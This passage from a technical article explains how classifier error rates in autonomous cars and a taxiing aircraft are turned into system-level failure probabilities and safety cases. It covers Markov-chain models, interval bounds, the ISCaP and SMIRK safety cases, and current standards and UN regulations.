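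P(s, s′) = Σ_y α(y | s) · [f(s, g(y)) = s′]

The square bracket is 1 if report y leads to s′ and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up the probabilities of all reports that lead to s′.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker, such as the programs PRISM and Storm, calculates the probability h(s) of ending in failure from each state. It sets h to 1 for a collision and to 0 for a safe stop. For every other state:

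h(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · h(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′

### Three chances to detect a pedestrian

In the braking example, the car has to detect the pedestrian between 60 m and 21 m. Suppose we divide this distance into three stages of 13 m, and the car stops in time if the classifier reports the pedestrian in any of them. The table uses invented probabilities that the classifier misses the pedestrian throughout a stage.

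| Light | Far | Middle | Near | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| Night | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10.5% |
| Miss rates averaged first | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 3.4% |

By day, the failure probability is 0.05 for a car that reaches the near stage without a detection, 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 from the middle stage, and 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 from the far stage.

If half of all drives are at night, the true average is 5.5%. Averaging the miss rates first gives only 3.4%, because this treats the light as if it changed at random between stages, but a pedestrian who is hard to see at 60 m because it is night is still hard to see at 30 m.

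The same problem can arise among images taken by day or among those taken by night, as it did with the 28 images of one pedestrian. Multiplying the three rates assumes that misses are independent of one another within each condition. Suppose the classifier never detects 2% of daytime pedestrians because of their clothing, and misses the others independently, at rates that leave the three daytime averages unchanged. The failure probability is then 2.2% instead of 0.4%.

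### When a wrong class does no harm

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) applies this method to a simulated car on a road of 65 cells. The pavement beside cell 57 has a pedestrian, another object or nothing on it. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. Its speed is measured in cells per step and can change by only one unit at a time. In the paper's illustrative confusion matrix, the classifier reports a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15 and as an empty pavement with probability 3/15.

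A car that starts at ten cells per step can stop in time only if it slows down at every step. It also slows down for other objects, so the first nine reports can be either "pedestrian" or "object", but the last must be "pedestrian":

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895

The paper prints this result as 0.895, with the decimal point misplaced. The car therefore stops for the pedestrian in only 9% of cases, although the classifier's recall is 67%. Confusing the pedestrian with another object does no harm in the first nine steps but causes a failure in the tenth. Slower cars did better because they had more chances to recover from an error.

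The calculation also shows that higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but the accompanying loss of precision made it stop unnecessarily more often. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either measure alone cannot satisfy all the requirements.

*Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection* (2023), a later paper by the same team, adapts the confusion matrix to the planner's needs. It uses a separate matrix for each range of distances and counts whether the detector reports at least one pedestrian in that range, since a car stops for a group just as it does for one person. If a detector finds each of three pedestrians independently with probability 0.8, it finds all three 51% of the time and at least one 99% of the time. People in a group share the same light and often hide one another, so the detector's misses are rarely independent. Counting per group avoids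 assuming that they are.

The new matrices gave less pessimistic results for the whole system with the YOLOv3 detector and nuScenes images. The analysis assumed stationary surroundings and perfectly located objects.

*EPSM* (2025) proposes a safety metric that does not require modelling the closed loop. The metric scores object and lane detection jointly, for single images or tracked objects, and weights errors by how severe their consequences could be. It needs only recorded data, but the paper states that it cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

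### An aircraft on a taxiway

The best-studied real network in this field is TaxiNet, part of an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) treated the network as a classifier by dividing the distances into five classes and the headings into three. A run fails if the aircraft is more than 8 m from the line or points more than 35° away from it.

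The confusion matrices are based on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified 67.5% of images correctly, 30.4% as turned to the left and 2.1% as turned to the right. When the aircraft was on the centre line, the network classified 84.2% of images correctly, 14.8% as right of the line and 1.0% as left of it.

These figures give the probability of each first move for an aircraft that is centred and pointing straight ahead. With probability 0.842 × 0.304, or 26%, the network reports it as centred but turned to the left, and the controller steers right to compensate. Over all combinations of reports, the aircraft continues straight with probability 61%, turns left with 12% and turns right with 27%. After an unnecessary right turn, there is a 3.7% chance that further errors make it turn right again and exceed 35°. The probability of failure within two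 steps is therefore about 1%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a run-time guard, which checks the network's internal values for patterns that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after several failed checks in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on these was 76%, compared with 70% overall. The calculated failure probability was also lower with the guard included.

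The model assumes that every new image passes with the same 82.1% probability. With a limit of ten attempts, the calculated probability that all ten fail, and so of having to stop, is about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun caused the first failure, it would probably cause the next nine as well.

The probabilities in the table are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate confidence intervals for the final result, but the program could handle no more than four steps within two hours. They also left out transitions that never occurred in the data. For example, the network reported none of the 2,101 images of a left-turned aircraft as turned to the right. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of this error could be as high as 0.14%, even if the images are independent.

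### One matrix for bright light and one for darkness

The 2023 study used a single matrix for all lighting conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) separated the bright images from the dark ones and found that heading accuracy was 91.25% in bright images and 53.87% in dark ones. The kinds of error differed too. For a centred aircraft pointing straight ahead, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and mistook 44 for a left turn, compared with 499 and 621 in the dark.

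The table gives the worst-case probability that the aircraft fails within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% chance that it starts centred and straight.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled failure probability of 0.307 is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and little more than half the figure for a dark one. It is less misleading as an average over both. The overall accuracy of 70% implies that about 43% of the images were bright. If the same share of runs were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, the average failure probability would be at most 0.33. Pooling can therefore give a reasonable average and still hide that the system should not operate in the dark.

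Watson and colleagues advise taking the calculated probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified. In the TaxiNet model, for instance, a single turn moves the aircraft into the next position class, and each class is 3.2 m wide. The comparison between light and dark is more informative than either probability.

### When the order of conditions is unknown

To analyse longer journeys, Watson and colleagues summarise each scenario, such as 20 steps in the dark, with a matrix A and a list b. A gives the probability of moving from each starting state to each final state without failing, and b gives the probability of failing from each starting state. For one scenario after another, the summaries combine as follows:

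A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The second formula adds the failures in the first scenario to those in the second. A computer has to calculate each summary only once, which took 80 seconds for TaxiNet, and can then combine the summaries in any order.

Often nobody knows the order or number of conditions in advance. For this case, Watson and colleagues prove a rule that uses a condition φ on the probabilities of the starting states, such as a limit on how likely the aircraft is to start far from the line. The rule has two requirements for every kind of scenario:

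- If φ holds at the start, the probability of failure is at most ε.
- If φ holds at the start and the system does not fail, φ holds again at the end.

The probability of failure in any sequence of k scenarios is then at most:

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark conditions, the rule's requirements provably hold with an ε of 0.306. The bound on the probability of failure is then 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five, so it is useless as evidence of safety. In bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6% after ten scenarios. To keep the bound below 1% over 1,000 scenarios, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

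They also applied the method to a simulated model racing car that locates itself with lidar. Over four track segments, the failure probability was 33.8% for left turns, 6.9% for right turns and zero for straights. They proved that it stays zero on straights over any number of segments. The proof holds only for the error probabilities in the model, which came from 1,000 simulated lidar readings per state. An error that never appears in 1,000 readings could still have a probability of 0.3%.

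### Intervals instead of single probabilities

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu et al., 2025) replaces each estimated probability with an interval. The model checker then searches the intervals for the values that make failure most likely. If we don't know whether the car in the pedestrian example is driving by day or night, the three miss probabilities lie in the ranges 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.5 and 0.05–0.3. The failure probability is then between 0.4% and 10.5%.

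Their perception model is conservative, meaning that its intervals should contain the true probabilities. They build it in three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Calculate an exact binomial confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. The permitted risk of error is shared among the bins, so with 40 bins and a total risk of 5%, each gets 0.125%.
3. Widen each interval, because the detection rate also changes within a bin. To estimate this change, they fit a smooth logistic curve to all the data and measure how much it rises or falls across the bin.

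Wider bins contain more images, which narrows the intervals in the second step, but the detection rate also changes more within each bin, so the third step widens the intervals more. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that, with the chosen confidence, the true probability of avoiding a collision lies within the calculated range. The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does, and that the model of control and motion is conservative.

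They tested the method in the CARLA simulator with a YOLO11 network and a stationary car as the obstacle. To measure detection rates, they drove a second car towards the obstacle 500 times at 6 m/s. In another 500 runs, the second car started 50 m away at 20 m/s and braked when its network detected the obstacle. It crashed in 330 of those runs. The table shows whether each model's range contained the measured probability of avoiding a crash.

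| Perception model | Contained the measured probability |
|---|---|
| Single estimates, as in earlier work | Never |
| Binomial intervals without widening | Only with narrow bins |
| Intervals from the fitted curve alone | Not with narrow bins |
| Binomial intervals with widening | At every bin width tested |

Comparing the models with complete drives gives stronger evidence than a calculation alone. It also shows that the usual shortcut of entering measured rates directly can give the wrong answer, even when the data come from the same simulator and obstacle.

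The binomial intervals still treat the images as independent. The 181,000 images used to measure detection rates came from only 500 approaches, so a 5 m bin contains about 4,300 images but at most 500 approaches. If the images from one approach are nearly identical, the 95% margin for a detection rate near 50% is about ±4.4 percentage points instead of ±1.5. The widening may have made up for this in the experiment, but the proof does not cover dependence between images.

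### Checking the intervals in a new environment

An interval model built from clear-weather data may be wrong in fog. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a validation step that uses labelled data from the deployment environment. For each state, the method counts the network's outputs in the new data and calculates a Bayesian posterior distribution over the probabilities of those outputs. The share of this distribution inside the original intervals is the confidence that the model still applies to that state.

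The combined statement is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system meets the requirement in its new environment with probability at least 1 − β. The model checker provides β, and the new data provide γ.

Their first test was a simulated agent that knows its own position but receives only noisy estimates of the position of the waypoint it must reach. The model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. For four datasets from the original environment, the confidence was between 65% and 78%, and the agent always succeeded. For ten environments where the estimates were strongly biased, the confidence was zero, and the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs.

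The method therefore recognised large changes, but Peper and colleagues excluded smaller ones because they could not determine whether the model still covered them. Gradually thickening fog would produce such cases. The reported confidence is also the median over states, so up to half of the states may have a lower value. The theorem concerns the most conservative version, which uses the worst state, but the team found that version too sensitive to states with little data.

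The guarantee also depends heavily on the size of the cells that divide the space. In one comparison, reducing the cell width from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed success rate for the same system from 3.6% to 99.98%. A low guarantee can therefore mean that the model is too coarse.

In a second test, a camera-based network estimated the position of a small simulated car that had to climb a hill. The guaranteed success rate was 99.9% from two starting states, but in both, the car was already climbing at or near top speed.

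### Perception contracts

Perception contracts work in the opposite direction. Engineers start from the safety requirement and derive a limit on perception errors strict enough to prove the whole system safe. They must then show that the network stays within it. According to Peper and colleagues, researchers have used such limits to prove that a system never leaves a safe set of states or that it settles towards its target.

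In the pedestrian example, a contract could require the classifier never to miss a pedestrian throughout the near stage. If the classifier meets the contract, the car always stops in time, however many misses occur earlier and whether or not they are independent, so the analysis needs no probabilities.

With a near-stage miss rate of 5%, however, the classifier breaks the contract. Watson and colleagues note that contracts cannot quantify safety in that case, whereas the Markov chain still gives a failure probability. It is also hard to prove that a classifier never makes a particular error on real images. Testing can support only a claim such as "at most 1 in 1,000", which makes the contract probabilistic again. Peper and colleagues note that earlier work on contracts and perception models did not investigate what happens when the images change after the analysis.

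### What the models take for granted

All the probabilistic models divide the world into a finite number of states listed in advance. TaxiNet's states contain only position and heading. A stretch of worn centre line could mislead the network for many steps, but the model has no state for it, so it spreads those errors over the whole taxiway. Adding a state for worn markings would help if someone thinks of it and has labelled images of them.

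The basic Markov chain also assumes that errors depend only on the current state. Intervals relax this assumption slightly, because the error probability can vary within its interval from step to step. But the calculated bound is still too low if the interval's upper limit is 30% and a classifier that has just missed a pedestrian has a 90% chance of missing the same person again.

Engineers can include earlier reports in the state. The pedestrian model would then need the middle-stage miss rate for pedestrians already missed in the far stage, and the near-stage miss rate for those missed in both. Multiplying these by the far-stage miss rate gives exactly the share of recorded encounters in which the classifier missed the pedestrian throughout. For this simple controller, the model therefore gives the same result as counting failed encounters. Counting requires about 750 independent encounters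 without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.4%. The simpler model needs less data only because it assumes that misses in different stages are independent. Either model can still be used to recalculate the result after a change to the controller, as long as the change does not affect the images in ways that the states leave out.

Every state also needs representative data in every condition. In the 2023 TaxiNet data, 4,084 images showed the aircraft on the centre line, but only 398 showed it far to the left and 629 far to the right. The network correctly classified 84% of the centred images, 25% of those far to the left and 36% of those far to the right. The aircraft passes through these outer positions just before it leaves the taxiway, so the failure probability depends on the states with the least data. Dividing the images by lighting leaves even fewer for each state.

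A condition such as "dark" covers a range of light levels. The steering proofs by Ghalan and colleagues covered every strength of simulated fog within a defined set, while a confusion matrix reflects only the mix of strengths in the images used to compute it. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes in conditions to future work.

### Where calibrated scores could enter

The models described here use only the reported class or state, not the confidence score. A calibrated score gives the probability that a detection is correct, but each entry in the table is the probability of a report given the true state, so the score cannot simply replace an entry.

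The detector in the calibration example shows how to get from one to the other. It found 793 of 1,000 pedestrians, and its correct detections fell into three groups by score. For a true pedestrian, the possible reports and their probabilities are:

- high score, around 0.95: 52.8%
- medium score, around 0.75: 17.5%
- low score, around 0.55: 9.0%
- no detection: 20.7%

These figures come from counting labelled pedestrians, and they would be correct even if the scores were badly calibrated.

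Scores become useful if the controller responds to them. Suppose that at night, half of the misses in the far stage are weak detections just below the threshold, and that the car slows down for these. Slowing down gives the classifier a fourth chance to detect the pedestrian, with a miss probability of 0.3. If misses are independent, the failure probability falls from 10.5% to:

0.35 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 6.8%

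To calculate how often the car would slow down unnecessarily, the engineer also needs the probability of each score on an empty road. Calibration matters when choosing the score at which to slow down, because it shows what fraction of the low-scoring detections are real.

Scores could also serve as a run-time guard. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention confidence checks as one option for well-calibrated networks, but they could not use ready-made checks on TaxiNet, partly because it outputs distances and angles rather than class scores. They used rules about the network's internal values instead. None of the TaxiNet, interval or validation studies described here includes calibrated scores in its model.

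## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole vehicle and divides it into smaller claims, until a test, a proof or an analysis can support each one. The argument connecting claims about the vehicle to claims about the classifier is often missing. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites two sample claims from an earlier template. One is that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that a YOLOv3 detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

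### From a crash limit to an error rate per image

Salay and colleagues offer a template of their own, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). Its top claim is a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception, assuming that every other part of the vehicle works as designed. Engineers divide this limit in four steps:

1. List the hazardous misperception patterns. Each one pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. Every pattern gets a share of the limit, and a remainder r covers the patterns that nobody listed.
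2. Split each share into three factors: how often the scenario occurs (E), how often the errors occur in it (M), and how often they then end in a crash (C). Separate evidence has to show that no other sequence of errors could cause a crash in that scenario.
3. Split M by conditions that affect perception but not the car's motion, such as darkness or a crowded street. The share of each condition is q.
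4. Choose a formula for each condition that links M to the error rate in single images.

The steps combine into one formula:

P(crash) ≤ r + Σᵢ Eᵢ · Cᵢ · Σⱼ qᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ, where i runs over the patterns and j over the conditions

The fourth step produces the test metrics. For each pattern and condition, the tester measures the share of images with the hazardous error and adds a margin for sampling uncertainty. (The paper's definition counts the images without the error, but its results use the share with it.) A missed person on a distant pavement does not count, because that miss is not part of any hazardous pattern.

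Engineers can use the formula to turn a crash limit into requirements for the detector, or to estimate the crash probability from measured error rates. After retraining the detector, they only need to remeasure the image-level rates.

The remainder r is the hardest term to support. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. But human drivers caused those crashes, so the list is unlikely to include a failure like the changing labels in Tempe.

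### A limit for the pedestrian example

Suppose the vehicle's safety case allows 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour in which the car hits a pedestrian it could have seen from 60 m. If the car meets such a pedestrian once every 100 hours, the encounter rate E is 0.01 per hour. If we count every failure to report the pedestrian in time as a crash, the probability C that a failure leads to a crash is 1. The probability M of a failure in each encounter can then be at most 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000.

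The error pattern depends on the tracker. If the tracker confirms a pedestrian after five detections, four detections are as dangerous as none. The pattern is therefore "fewer than five detections in the 28 images between 60 m and 21 m". A pattern that included only pedestrians missed in all 28 images would fail the completeness check in step 2.

If 10% of the encounters happen at night, the engineers could allow a failure rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ at night and 5 × 10⁻⁶ by day:

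0.1 × 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.9 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵

The requirement for single images depends on the linking formula. If misses were independent, the detector could miss the pedestrian in 49% of night images and still meet the limit. But if some pedestrians are hard to see throughout the approach, even a much lower miss rate may not be enough. Engineers can treat these pedestrians as a separate condition with M = 1, but the limit then allows at most 1 in 100,000 encounters to involve such a pedestrian, even if nothing else fails.

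Counting whole encounters instead needs no linking formula. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 55,000 night encounters and 600,000 daytime ones without a failure. At one encounter per 100 hours, the car would have to drive about 67 million hours to collect the daytime encounters. ISCaP makes the requirement explicit but doesn't make rare failures easier to measure.

### A lidar detector and a stopped car

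Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern with real data. In their example, a car using the PointPillars lidar detector approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h and brakes gently. The detector processes 10 frames a second, and the tracker keeps the vehicle in its list until the detector has missed it nine times in a row.

Using physics and simulation, they found the shortest dangerous interruption of braking. It starts 19.65 m from the stopped vehicle and lasts 0.48 seconds, during which the car accelerates as hard as it can. That is five frames, so with the tracker's nine, at least 14 misses are necessary. Braking takes up to 55 frames. If each frame has an independent miss probability p, then:

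M ≤ Σₗ C(55, l) · pˡ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, where l runs from 14 to 55

They estimated p from frames of the KITTI dataset with a vehicle ahead, and calculated separate limits for crowded and ordinary scenes.

| Scene | Frames | Measured miss rate | With 99% margin | Limit on M | Highest share of scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 97.3% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ | 4.3% |

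The limit on M, weighted by these shares, is about 10⁻⁴. Assuming one such stop every 500 m, the probability of a crash is at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 36,000 frames per hour, this bound allows one crash in about 126 hours. The true rate may be far lower, since the calculation counts every case with 14 misses as a crash.

The detector missed fewer vehicles in crowded scenes, but these scenes account for 89% of the bound because the margin for only 67 frames is wide. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the whole bound would be about nine times lower. However, the margin comes from a normal approximation, which is poor for three misses in 67 frames. An exact binomial interval ends at about 15.5% instead of 11.0%, which makes the whole bound about 16 times higher. An assessor can use such a calculation to find where more data would help most, even if the final figure is unconvincing.

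The independence assumption matters more. Salay and colleagues concede that a detector will probably keep missing an unusual car it has missed once, and they propose a separate formula for such cars. If 1 in 1,000 stopped vehicles is one the detector always misses, M is at least 10⁻³, ten times the calculated limit.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Manufacturers rarely publish a complete safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), together with the code and data. It covers the pedestrian-recognition part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes six stages and 34 pieces of evidence, from the safety requirements to a log of known errors.

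SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road, by day, in clear weather, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than 4 seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then compares the detected figure with the training data and rejects it if it differs too much, which is meant to keep the car from braking for a traffic cone. If the figure also passes simple plausibility rules, the car brakes fully.

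The team trained the detector on three simulated people. Separate engineers tested it on three others (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) in 208,884 images. The table compares the results with four of the requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
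| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It had to process 10 images a second, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds.

SMIRK's complete component fails the sequence requirement that Borg and colleagues state, which is 99% of sequences. They judge the results against 97%, which the component meets, and conclude that SMIRK met all the requirements.

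The monitor caused most of the misses. It rejected every simple shape, as intended, but it raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Over all distances, 92% of the additional misses were images of the construction worker. Once the monitor has rejected a figure, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter, so these misses occur in consecutive images. The test has many images but only three people, and the average miss rate of 3.2% obscures the weakness found with one of them.

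The team then tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of values appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking barely reduced the car's speed. In the other, braking cut the speed from 11 to 3 m/s. SMIRK also passed 25 slightly altered copies of these scenarios and never braked for a simple shape. Even if all 50 pedestrian scenarios were independent random samples, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Four of the original 25 scenarios involved the construction worker, and none revealed the monitor's problem.

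Borg and colleagues are open about other limits:

- They warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.
- The simulated world contains nothing that the team did not add, so the detector has seen very few objects that could be mistaken for a person.
- All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all simple shapes share a cruder one.
- The monitor is unreliable within 10 m, so SMIRK switches it off there.
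- SMIRK is not designed for people who are sitting or lying on the road, and the case does not cover attacks.
- They have not analysed how SMIRK would work alongside a car's other assistance systems.

The SMIRK safety case also lacks the link that ISCaP supplies between a permitted crash rate and the perception requirements. The team took the 93% requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it worked in their simulator. An assessor can therefore see from the safety case how well SMIRK met its requirements, but cannot calculate how many pedestrians a car with SMIRK would hit.

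### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, complements the older car standard ISO 26262. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a detector works as built but misses people in dark coats. Developers must test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Borg and colleagues point out that such standards leave each organisation to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

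*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies this thinking to machine learning in mass-produced vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems developers can use to support a safety claim, but ISO notes that it does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. A draft from August 2024 has a clause on metrics and the design of thresholds. ISO/PAS 8800 has been marked for revision since February 2026. UL 4600, an American standard (third edition, 2023), lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address but does not set a required level of safety performance.

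Aviation guidance corresponds more closely to the methods for robustness. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its second guidance paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist or work with people. In it, EASA asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable under small input changes and robust in adverse conditions. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set out to write a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. An applicant still has to justify the choice of input changes that a proof must cover.

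A United Nations forum adopted two sets of rules for driverless cars in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 gives countries a framework for their own rules, and UN Regulation No. 185 provides for participating countries to recognise one another's approvals. Regulation No. 185 is not yet final. Countries have six months to object, and that period cannot end before 28 January 2027, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

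According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, produce a safety case, and monitor the cars once they are in use. Japan's representative told the forum in March, GlobalAutoRegs reports, that the drafts relied more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise finds no single performance threshold in the draft. The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026.

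This flexibility is justified because a fixed limit on ECE, for instance, would reward a developer for keeping thousands of easy background detections. But the flexibility also means that two approval authorities could reach different verdicts on the same calibration report. Regulators are working on this. A guidance document submitted to the forum's November 2026 session covers test environments and the structure of safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

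### Matching evidence to claims

A safety case has to state what each piece of evidence assumes. For each assumption, the table also includes a suggested check that could show, while cars are in use, that it no longer holds.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Main assumption | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration figure | Of detections scored 0.9, about 90% are correct | The mix of easy and hard cases behind each score stays the same | Compare scores at long range with what the sensors find at close range |
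| Conformal limit | The average miss rate is at most, say, 10% | New images are exchangeable with the calibration images | Identify weather and light, and count objects that lidar finds and the camera misses |
| Network proof | No image in the set changes the class | The set contains the changes that occur on the road | Measure how far camera images lie from the nearest modelled image |
| Sampled error rate | At most 1 in 10,000 images is wrong | Test images are independent and representative | Compare the fleet's mix of roads, weather and road users with the test sample |
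| Scenario test | The car stops in the tested scenarios | It behaves similarly between the tested values | Record real encounters that fall outside the tested ranges, and near misses |
| Closed-loop calculation | The scenario fails with at most a stated probability | Errors depend only on the states in the model | Compare the length of real runs of misses with the model's prediction |

Checks on conditions work faster than checks on error rates. A light sensor can detect darkness at once, but if the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 encounters instead of the permitted 1 in 10,000, a car will on average have 1,000 encounters before its first failure. Detecting such a change early requires pooling data across a fleet, and a car cannot record a failure if all its sensors miss the same person.

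Monitors also make errors. One that wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 images would raise 36 false alarms an hour at 10 images a second. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces this number but delays the response. False alarms can also cause missed detections, as in SMIRK, where they suppressed reports of real pedestrians. The safety case should therefore treat the detector and its monitor as one component and measure their combined miss rate. It should also specify what the car does after an alarm; slowing down is usually safer than ignoring the object.

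### Driving systems without a separate classifier

Some driving systems are trained end to end, so one network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or a steering command. The steering networks that Ghalan and colleagues verified are small examples. Such a network need not produce boxes, classes or confidence scores, so there may be no miss rate to measure and nothing to calibrate. An assessor can still define a hazardous pattern by the car's behaviour, such as "has not begun to brake 14 m from the pedestrian". Scenario tests and sampling still work, and proofs can cover the steering angle.

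The UN rules do not seem to rule out such designs. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), describes the rules as technology neutral. The dispute is about whether developers should keep an object list that people can inspect.

One argument for keeping the object list is that it helps investigators diagnose failures. With only a steering command on record, investigators of the Tempe crash would have known that the car did not brake but not whether it had detected the woman. The other argument is that an object list reduces the testing needed. Showing through driving alone that a car meets a strict limit on fatal accidents would take billions of hours, and retraining the network could make those hours obsolete. With an object list, engineers can test perception separately and reuse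 the analysis of the scenarios, as in ISCaP.

Advocates of testing only the whole system can reply that the object list is a poor measure of safety. In Waymo's school bus recall, the sensors worked and the fault lay in predicting behaviour. The list can also omit useful information, such as a pedestrian's glance towards the car, which an end-to-end network might use. And if developers add an object list to such a network as an extra output, the part that controls the car may not depend on it. Suppose that the network lists the pedestrian in time in 990 of 1,000 staged encounters, but the car brakes in time in only 950. Then in at least 40 encounters, the car failed to brake in time even though the network had listed the pedestrian in time.

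Both designs need tests of the whole system. An object list adds to the evidence only if the car's actions depend on it. Engineers can test this by removing a pedestrian from the list or its internal representation and checking whether the car no longer brakes. If the car's actions don't depend on the list, it may still help investigators, but its miss rate can't support a claim about collisions.

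A compromise is to let the end-to-end network drive but allow a separate detector to brake, like the Volvo system that Uber had switched off in Tempe. Engineers can then assess this detector with all the methods for classifiers. As with redundant sensors, the benefit depends on how rarely the two fail together, so the detector should not rely on the same cameras as the network.
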